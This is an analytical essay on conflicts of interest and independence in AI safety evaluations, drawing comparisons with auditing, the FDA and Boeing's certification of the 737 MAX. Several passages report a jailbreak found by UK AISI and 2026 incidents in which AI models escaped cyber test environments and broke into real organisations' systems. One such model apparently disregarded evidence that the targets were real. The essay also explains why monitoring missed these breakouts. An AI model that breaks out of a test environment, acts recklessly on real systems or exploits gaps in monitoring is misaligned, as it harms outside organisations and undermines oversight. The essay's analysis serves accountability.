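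In cyber, evaluators often keep their tests secret for commercial reasons. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the model's results on two of the firm's proprietary test suites. Keeping the tasks private gives Irregular something to sell and protects the tasks from use in training. But another security firm that doubted the findings would have to build its own tasks to check them.

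### What government institutes add

A government institute can hire people with clearances, let them work on classified threats and pay them from public funds. The two most important institutes here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. They recruit from the same small pool as the developers and contractors, so when an institute hires a virologist, fewer are left for everyone else.

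Public salaries remove the financial tie to developers, but the institutes still need access to the models. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to evaluate the most powerful models of Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, following earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The department's announcement later disappeared from its website.

Specialists at the British institute, UK AISI, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The institute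 had the skill to find a fault and the freedom to report it, which are the two parts of DeAngelo's formula from auditing, but it still could not verify the safeguards OpenAI released.

An institute also has to leave out details that would help attackers, so it can announce that a jailbreak exists but not fully explain it. And it often tests models in configurations that outsiders cannot get. After an incident in its cyber tests, discussed below, UK AISI noted that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had used. An independent security expert who doubted the institute's conclusions could not repeat the test.

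### SecureBio's virology test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. They wrote its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists. Many of the questions came from obscure practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and many combined text with an image. The developers tried to make the questions hard to answer with a web search. Cai describes the task as reading about an experiment that has gone wrong and deciding which factors matter.

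To measure human performance, the developers gave virologists questions from their own narrow specialities. Nobody answered a question they had helped to write or review, which is a sensible precaution because people find their own questions easy. The need for this rule also shows how small the field is, and it suggests that some of the people who wrote the test also took it to set the human baseline. If they shared a mistaken belief about a laboratory method, it could affect both the answer key and the expert scores.

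The developers then ranked the models of the time against the experts:

| Model | Percentage of experts it outscored, or its percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 |
| OpenAI o1 | 89 |
| OpenAI o3 | 95 |

Experts got only 21.1% right on the text-only part that Reflection used for Beam, so a model can outscore a typical expert while getting most of the questions wrong. If the test works as Cai's description suggests, the experts still did much better than chance on very hard questions. A test-taker would have to decide whether each of five factors matters, which gives 32 possible answers, so a guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options.

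Percentiles also quickly stopped being useful. By April 2025 only about one expert in 20 did better than o3, which left almost no room to show that a later model had improved. Cai says that models have since passed human experts on many biology tests, and that many of these tests are "pretty much saturated", with scores too close to the top to tell models apart. Scores from 2025 and 2026 also may not cover the same questions, since Reflection counts 279 questions in the test, 43 fewer than in 2025.

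The test's developers also criticised how AI companies use expert scores, warning that some were setting their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, whose skills are certainly enough to cause serious harm, would fall below them. Companies gain from a high threshold because crossing it may mean delaying a model or adding safeguards. Outsiders could see this problem because they had measured what experts score. The article has no mention of who paid for the test, which readers would also want to know.

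### When developers share a test

According to the summary of its Mythos Preview report, Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, as Reflection does. When companies share a test, dozens of virologists have to do the work only once, and readers can compare models from different companies. The Johns Hopkins Center recommended a standard set of tests partly for these reasons, and added that experts could review and update a central set regularly.

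The drawback of a shared test is that its mistakes affect everyone who uses it. Suppose three developers' models all have the same dangerous skill, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If each developer uses a different test, and the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss the skill is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all use the same test, the chance could be as high as 20%. Three reassuring results from one test are much weaker evidence than three from independent tests. For real tests written by different people, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because virologists with similar training may overlook the same things.

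Writing a shared test also leaves fewer experts to check it independently. If there are 300 virologists from top programmes, the 57 who wrote this test would be almost a fifth of them, although some of the 57 may have come from elsewhere. SecureBio has also helped Anthropic build other biology tests, while Anthropic's models take the shared one. Nobody has shown that this tie has affected a question or a score, but a rival developer could reasonably ask about it.

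SecureBio has tried to make its evaluations less narrow. Cai acknowledges that the Virology Capabilities Test covers only a single question and answer, whereas a real user could ask for more help. The newer ABC-Bench tests AI agents on biological tasks, and ABLE measures whether models make specialised biology software easier to use. SecureBio has also tried some model-written protocols in a laboratory, which gives it evidence that does not depend on what virologists believe should happen. These tests still come largely from one organisation, so they protect against the weaknesses of a single format better than against a mistaken idea of which threats matter.

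### One supplier behind the cyber incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cyber tests. All four companies had used environments from Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against simulated targets. The developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so keeping them inside the simulation was essential.

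The companies describe the division of work differently. Anthropic says that Irregular built the environments and that Anthropic regularly used these evaluations before releasing a model. Anthropic wrongly told its model, Claude, in its instructions that there was no internet access. It blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular ran the tests of its models. Reuters said the same of Google's models in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Meta, as quoted by CTV News, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

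| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer learned of them | When it disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own reviews in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | As for Meta | 18 September |

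Anthropic found the fault only after OpenAI disclosed a different incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The warning went from one customer to the outside evaluator and then to the other customers, but a developer that hires an independent tester would hope for the warning to come from the tester.

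In August, Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate, when it noticed a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported it on 9 September and withdrew part of its earlier explanation. In July it had mostly blamed the faulty setup, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were simulated. It now thought that Claude had also disregarded evidence that they were real and behaved recklessly. Preparing for an outside investigation had improved Anthropic's account before METR reported anything.

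The break-ins went unnoticed for six months partly because they were very rare. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading transcripts at random would have needed to read about 16,000 to have an even chance of finding one. The work was also hurried. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the trouble tended to appear late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Automatic monitoring is also difficult because a cyber test consists of behaviour that looks like an attack.

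Rarity is a weaker excuse for missing the open internet connection. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking internet access before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was taken aback by the developers' failure to monitor their models in real time. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned the company's own safeguards and monitoring, even though Meta had blamed its supplier.

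It is hard to assign the blame more precisely. Irregular admits that it gave a fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and that its environment had unintended internet access. It adds that realistic tests sometimes need such access because real attackers use the internet. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). This fits Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding better than it fits a simple error by one side. When two companies share a test, each can assume that the other has checked the connection. Anthropic said that it would fix its procedures as though it were entirely responsible.

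The accounts also differ on how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to one scenario and says its customers' later disclosures concern the same one. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be referring only to the scenario that affected several customers, since its report concentrates on that one. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic has withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations its models attacked.

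The timing of Irregular's public report is the clearest sign of its dependence on its customers. Irregular says it informed the affected parties but waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their own processes. Google's incidents became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the developers. Confidentiality can be reasonable while a company repairs the damage, but Irregular says it had fixed the known problems weeks before Google's confirmation. An evaluator with no clients to consider would have had less reason to wait.

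UK AISI also had an incident at about the same time. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. The tests began on 25 July. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute counted 19 events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was also involved and that the institute reported the incident on 4 August, a week after detecting it.

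The institute therefore found its own fault within days and published it promptly, whereas a customer found Irregular's after months. One incident on each side does not show that public evaluators are more careful, and the institute had more reason to watch its connection because it had opened it on purpose. Despite its expertise, the institute had told the models which systems to leave alone without explaining how they could use the open internet. UK AISI asked METR, which was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, to review what went wrong.

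## Disclosing conflicts of interest and excluding conflicted experts

After the cyber incidents of 2026, both Anthropic and UK AISI asked METR for an outside view of what had gone wrong. METR has ties to developers itself, but few other organisations could have done the work. The usual ways to handle such ties are to publish them (disclosure) or to have the person who has them withdraw (recusal). Recusal removes the bias but also loses the person's expertise, while disclosure keeps the expertise and leaves readers to work out how far to discount the result.

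### The rules in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests and studies AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore wrote the rules they now apply to themselves. They know the work better than anyone else, but they have a reason to avoid rules that would exclude them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the Forum's twelve members as closely linked to one another and to the industry. Examples include a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of the organisation Guidelight, who had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

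Conflicts of interest are only part of AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues describe it, an evaluator also needs enough time and computing power, and at a minimum the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model. These are its main rules on independence:

| Subject | Rule | If the evaluator doesn't meet it or has such a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The evaluation falls short of the standard |
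| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | The evaluation falls short of the standard |
| Equity (section 2.4, item 3) | The evaluator declares equity stakes, including one that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator | Disclosure |
| Employment (section 2.4, item 5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Disclosure |
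| Other conflicts (section 2.4) | The evaluator discloses any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | Disclosure |

For most of the ties in the table, the standard only requires disclosure to readers. A virologist who owns part of a rival company can still work on an evaluation that meets the standard, provided the report mentions the stake. A checklist at the end turns the rules into questions, which makes omissions easier to spot. Others can check an evaluator's "no" to a direct question about employment, whereas silence about a friendship could be an honest judgement that it didn't matter.

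In September 2026, after several developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum set out conditions for that arrangement in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for these evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings and to keep full editorial control. It would also rule out evaluation organisations that developers own or govern, or that have other significant business with them.

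The ban on payment tied to findings addresses the crudest form of influence. An evaluator on a flat fee easily complies, even if everyone involved understands that a harsh report will end the contract. Editorial control is harder for evaluators to get. In a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) explained that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and written the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved the final version. Anthropic therefore had some say in the wording even though it did not pay METR.

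A month later, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let the company veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about the finished review, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften a sentence before the developer sees it, and a record of redactions would not show that.

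### Who may own shares

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a firmer rule on equity than AEF-1. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members would disclose theirs. The paper also recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods, and standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can lose money the day the report comes out, while a consultant on a fixed fee is paid the same whatever this month's test finds. If the evaluator holds $200,000 of shares and a bad result lowers their price by 5%, reporting it costs the evaluator $10,000. The proposal focuses on the lead auditor because that person signs off on the conclusions. It still allows a virologist with shares to help a lead auditor who has none.

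That division works less well when the lead auditor doesn't understand the subject. If only the virologist can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one, the lead auditor will probably accept the virologist's grades, and a shareholder will have decided the result. Teams would need to apply the ban to whoever makes the decisive technical judgement, whatever their title.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) takes a simpler position: evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rule excludes little expertise, because people can sell their shares and keep their knowledge. Staff of a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell, but they would only need to recuse themselves until then. A virologist whose conflict comes from a past job or a friendship can't remove it this way.

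### Gaps in the checklist

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 2026) tests AEF-1 against an invented case. A father invests in his children's AI company. The son gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He wants the job and hopes for more evaluation work, so he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

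The charge applies only to the checklist's specific questions. The son could answer every one truthfully and still mislead his readers, which is a serious weakness in a checklist. But the general rule in Section 2.4 requires evaluators to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The son has several, and under any ordinary reading he would break that rule by keeping quiet about them.

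Bak-Coleman's best point is that the AEF-1 question doesn't cover recent employment. It covers whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who resigned last week can answer "no". One researcher joined METR from OpenAI and was later credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Another had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and was a listed contributor to the published safety report on its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o. Neither case shows that the person's judgement was biased, but readers might still want to know about the earlier work, and the question as worded didn't require anyone to disclose it.

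Scientific journals already ask about past interests. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A form from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) covers 36 months and lists interests including grants, consulting fees, payments for lectures, travel, stock and equipment. Evaluators could use most of that list unchanged. The equipment item would presumably cover free credits to run a developer's models, which a researcher might not think of as a gift.

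A look-back period of three years would cover much of the working life of many AI evaluators. The Forum could reasonably require them to disclose conflicts from that period, which would take a few lines on a form, without excluding them for those conflicts. Exclusion could remove the people who know most about how developers run their tests.

The wording also doesn't cover people who have a job offer from the company, or are discussing one, but don't yet work there. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so the general duty to disclose seems to have revealed the talks even though the specific question didn't. A question about offers and negotiations would be easy to add, though it would still miss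 people who only hope for a job.

Ownership by a competitor is more complicated. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the outside organisations that would assess it from within. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under item 3 of section 2.4. Section 2.2 wouldn't bar Goodfire, because it applies only to control by the developer under test. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor often has very little.

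AEF-1 is inconsistent about direct competitors. Its employment question covers them, but its rule against control doesn't, even though a company that controls an evaluator has far more influence over it than one that employs a single member of its staff. A competitor's influence could also make an evaluator too harsh, whereas the usual concern is leniency. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic might raise a false alarm about OpenAI, which could look like independence. The evaluator might also learn things about OpenAI's systems that Anthropic would like to know.

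Two American heart associations partly exclude conflicted experts from the panels that write their medical guidelines. They count a tie to a company as relevant if that company makes a product that competes with one the guideline discusses. A panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. This lets the panel use the expert's knowledge, but a persuasive expert can still influence how other members vote.

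The example of the invented son shows that the prompts miss family ties. His sister owns the shares and his father supplies the money, so questions about his own present employment reveal neither tie. The general duty should again lead him to disclose both, if he considers them conflicts or chooses to mention them. His father's position also raises the wider problem of donors who own stakes in AI companies.

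Longer disclosure forms may not help readers much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from grading virology answers, but readers of a virology test are probably no better at judging how much to discount the results. Disclosure is most useful to other experts, who can use it to decide which parts of the work to check.

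### Friends and shared offices

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. One reason was METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also reported that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that financial auditing rules would probably require it to recuse itself. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted.

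The comparison with accountants is fair but limited. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two audit partners' personal relationships with client executives. The charges did not depend on either partner owning shares. One partner had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and the other had a romantic relationship with a different client's chief accounting officer.

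But Ernst & Young could have put other partners on both audits, or the clients could have gone to another large firm. METR is much smaller, and few organisations can do the same work. A ban on social ties would also exclude many more people than a ban on owning shares. In the hypothetical calculation about classified virology tests, 15 people had clearance and no tie to a developer. If half of them had a close friend who worked at a developer, the ban would leave seven or eight, some of whom might be unavailable.

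The small pool of experts is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't make METR's ties harmless. METR can still keep a person away from work that a partner, housemate or close friend is responsible for, as an accounting firm would. To do that, it has to record individual ties internally, not just state that some exist. Sharing a building is harder to handle person by person, because everyone there may pick up the same views over lunch. METR could solve that problem by moving. It would have to pay rent and give up some convenience, but it wouldn't lose any experts.

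Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Even perfect recusal rules would not fix either problem.

### Experts who are both biased and informed

The best evidence on the downsides of excluding conflicted experts comes from research grants. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied roughly 100,000 applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed between 1992 and 2005. Committees of scientists scored the applications, and the scores largely determined which ones were funded. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work.

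A simple comparison would have been misleading, because reviewers tend to cite good scientists, who deserve more grants. The committees had both permanent and temporary members with similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence over the results. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. If closeness didn't matter, the number of permanent reviewers should have made no difference.

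Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by roughly 2 to 3% in relative terms. To find out whether these reviewers were also better judges, Li needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on the grant. NIH applicants usually have substantial early results, so Li looked for papers on the same topic published around the time of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li could therefore measure the quality of rejected applications as well as successful ones.

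Close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Li found that the link between quality and the committee's decision was about 30% stronger for applicants close to a permanent member, and estimated that removing close reviewers' influence would have lowered the quality of funded research, measured by citations, by 2 to 3%. Li is cautious in the published article, concluding that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

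A standard formula from statistics shows why the answer can depend on the number of experts. If several people estimate the same thing and share a bias, but their other errors are independent, then:

average squared error = bias² + (individual error)² ÷ number of people

As an invented example, suppose virologists with ties to a developer underrate a model's danger by 5 points on average on a 100-point scale, with a typical individual error of 8 points. Suppose also that biologists from other fields have no bias but a typical individual error of 12 points.

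| Number of people | Conflicted virologists | Unconflicted biologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 144 |
| 2 | 57 | 72 |
| 3 | 46 | 48 |
| 4 | 41 | 36 |

One conflicted virologist does better than one unconflicted biologist, but four of the biologists do better than four of the virologists, because averaging reduces individual error but not a shared bias. Excluding conflicted experts is therefore most attractive when many unconflicted people are available, which is seldom true of the tests discussed here. The biologists' advantage also disappears if they all lack the same piece of laboratory knowledge, because their errors then won't cancel out.

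Li's results don't transfer directly to paid evaluators. The study measured reviewers' bias toward their own field, and the NIH already barred them from judging applications by close collaborators or colleagues from their own institution. A consultant who wants another contract from the developer may be much more biased than a scientist who likes a certain kind of research. Mistakes can also do more harm, since a committee that backs a mediocre project wastes a grant, while an evaluator who misses a dangerous ability may contribute to serious harm. Li's findings are better evidence for keeping evaluators with shared intellectual interests than for keeping those on the developer's payroll.

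### One company or several

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) compared committee members' votes with their reported financial interests. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

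Pham-Kanter reported odds ratios relative to members with no financial ties. The last column converts them into percentage chances of siding with the sponsor, assuming a member without ties has a 50% chance.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

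Members with ties only to the sponsor were noticeably more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant for members with ties to several companies. The effect was largest among those who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. A scientist in that role receives a fee, but also regularly advises the company and may come to identify with its plans.

The comparison between one company and several is weaker than it looks. The published p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.75 for the 1.16 figure. That range includes 1.49, so members with several ties might be just as biased as those with one. The members also chose their own ties, and scientists whom many companies want to hire may be more eminent, and care more about their reputations, than those who work for only one. The FDA had already screened the members, so the study has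 no data on people whose conflicts were serious enough to keep them off a committee.

### Waivers when experts are scarce

The FDA has a formal way to use an expert it would normally exclude from an advisory committee. US law bars government employees, including temporary members of these committees, from official matters that affect their own financial interests. Before a meeting, members report their investments, grants and consulting work, and agency staff compare them with the drugs and companies on the agenda. If staff find a conflict, the FDA can look for someone else, or grant a waiver if its need for the expert's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest.

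The agency must publish the waiver before the meeting, normally at least 15 days ahead, along with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. Critics then have time to object, and the committee knows about the tie when it discusses the drug. A 2007 law limited the number of waivers and allowed them only for people whose expertise was essential to the committee. Congress removed both restrictions in 2012, partly because the FDA was having trouble filling its committees.

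An AI evaluator could adapt this procedure fairly easily. For a new virology test, it would first look for experts without ties and record whom it had approached. If it still needed a virologist who consulted for the developer, it would publish the tie, the reason for using that person and the limits on their role before the test began. Even if the virologist was entirely fair, other evaluators would learn from the record which skills were scarce.

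It is less clear who should grant the waiver. The FDA doesn't sell drugs, so it can weigh a member's conflict with some detachment. An AI evaluation organisation would be granting waivers to its own staff, often with a deadline approaching. The European Union's food safety authority, EFSA, splits the decision between two departments. Its scientific units assess an expert's declared interests, and its legal services validate the assessment. Staff also check a sample of declarations for accuracy twice a year. A review of the policy called the system robust. A small nonprofit has no separate department for this, and the AI Evaluator Forum would be an awkward substitute as long as the people who seek waivers also run it.

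### Evaluators with several clients

Many of the outside experts in biosecurity and cyber, including those at Irregular, work for more than one developer. If Pham-Kanter's finding applies here, these experts may be less biased than consultants who depend on a single developer. A seat on one developer's advisory board would then deserve more suspicion than small contracts with three developers, and a rule that only counted ties would rank them in the wrong order.

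When an evaluator with several clients ranks their models, favouring one client means being unfair to another, so the conflicts roughly cancel. But when the evaluator decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need costly safeguards, all the clients may prefer the same answer. A virologist who persuades the field to lower the threshold for concern would make every developer that pays them more likely to need those safeguards. Drug companies also share some interests, but an FDA committee usually votes on one company's product, and a competitor may benefit if it fails.

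FDA committees also dilute individual bias, which most AI evaluations can't do. Pham-Kanter's data contain about 13 votes per question, so one member with a conflict rarely decides the outcome. An AI evaluation may have only one virologist, who helps choose the skill to test, writes the questions and grades the answers. FDA members, by contrast, judge clinical trials that others have already run and that agency staff have analysed.

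These differences favour limiting what conflicted experts do over banning them. An evaluator could let a virologist with several clients write questions and explain what the answers mean, much as the heart associations let conflicted members join the discussion. Someone without ties would set the threshold beforehand and sign the conclusion. If the virologist's only client is the developer under test, the evidence supports searching hard for someone else first, and publishing a waiver if the search fails.

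## Separating test writers from model builders

A virologist who advises a developer can write test questions while someone with no ties to the developer sets the threshold, but this arrangement fails if the virologist shows the questions to the people training the model. Evaluators try to prevent this with a firewall, a rule or technical barrier that keeps test writers and test items apart from the people who train or sell the model. Some firewalls separate people, by giving testers their own managers, protecting their pay or letting them stop a release. Others restrict access to test questions, answers and unpublished results.

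Something always has to pass through. Testers need access to the model, and a model can't answer a question without receiving it.

| What the firewall protects | What still passes through | Who can open it | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' reporting line | Findings and requests for access | Senior executives | Old managers still assign the testers' work |
| Testers' pay and careers | A salary from the developer | Whoever sets pay and chooses whom to lay off | Testers with unwelcome findings fall behind their colleagues |
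| Right to stop a release | The testers' recommendation | The chief executive or the board | The model comes out despite a recorded objection |
| Test questions | Each question the model has to answer | The test's owner, or anyone who can read the model's logs | The model does much better on these questions than on unseen ones |
| Answers | Nothing, if the evaluator does the grading | The test's owner | The model repeats a mistake in the answer key |
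| Results before publication | Details the developer needs to correct errors | The evaluator, or a developer with a contractual right of approval | The draft and the published report differ |

Breaches of independence between people are harder to detect than leaks of test questions into training data. A model that has trained on a test's questions will usually do suspiciously well on them, but there is no trace when a tester softens a conclusion to protect a promotion.

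### Who runs the tests inside a developer

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams typically test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and internal staff typically also assess whether these work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can add to this process, but the Forum doesn't see them as a replacement.

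OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks left the final decision about releasing a model with executives. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards. The company's leadership could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and let staff report violations anonymously. Neither framework gave testers the right to stop a release, and executives who were also responsible for commercial success could overrule them.

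### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Aviation has used a stronger version of this arrangement for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to fully review the safety of Boeing's new designs (Stars and Stripes, 2021), so it relies on Boeing employees for much of the work. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they approve designs or witness tests. The current system, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005.

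The FAA meant to delegate mainly routine, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows that the agency moved far from that plan. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%).

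Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software, MCAS, played a central part in both. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found several cases in which Boeing's representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing, so in terms of DeAngelo's formula, they had found the faults but had not reported them to anyone who could act on them independently.

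A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, in which more than 520 members of the delegation unit took part. Of the FAA representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group said it had happened more than once. In their comments, participants mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

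Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, later stressed that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. This is compatible with the 39%, since people can know about a complaints procedure and still be afraid to use it. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* noted that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, not just the 737 MAX. The survey recorded what people felt, so it can't show how often pressure changed a safety decision.

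A ban on interference does little about representatives who already share the company's aims, and some may have acted on those aims without being pressured. At an April 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth described a Boeing memo that planned to play down MCAS to regulators, and said that a member of the delegation unit had approved the plan.

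### What changed after the crashes

The FAA already had some power to punish interference. In August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing, accusing the company of putting undue pressure on representatives at a South Carolina plant (Werfelman 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). Congress went further that December with a law that prohibited putting undue pressure on representatives or assigning them work unrelated to certification (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The law also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to make full use of delegation.

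Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer has selected for this role since January 2022, and it can withdraw approval at any time. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners face fines if they interfere with a representative's work. Representatives must promptly report interference to a designated company office, which investigates and reports to the FAA. But the manufacturer or one of its suppliers still employs and pays them.

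Later surveys produced lower figures than 39%, but their questions were different. In mid-2021, before the approval rule took effect, 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA interviewed raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). In a later survey commissioned by Boeing, 24.1% of respondents had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* describes this as an improvement on an internal survey from 2019. The improvement may be real, but it came after two crashes, a new law and a reorganisation, so we can't tell which of them helped.

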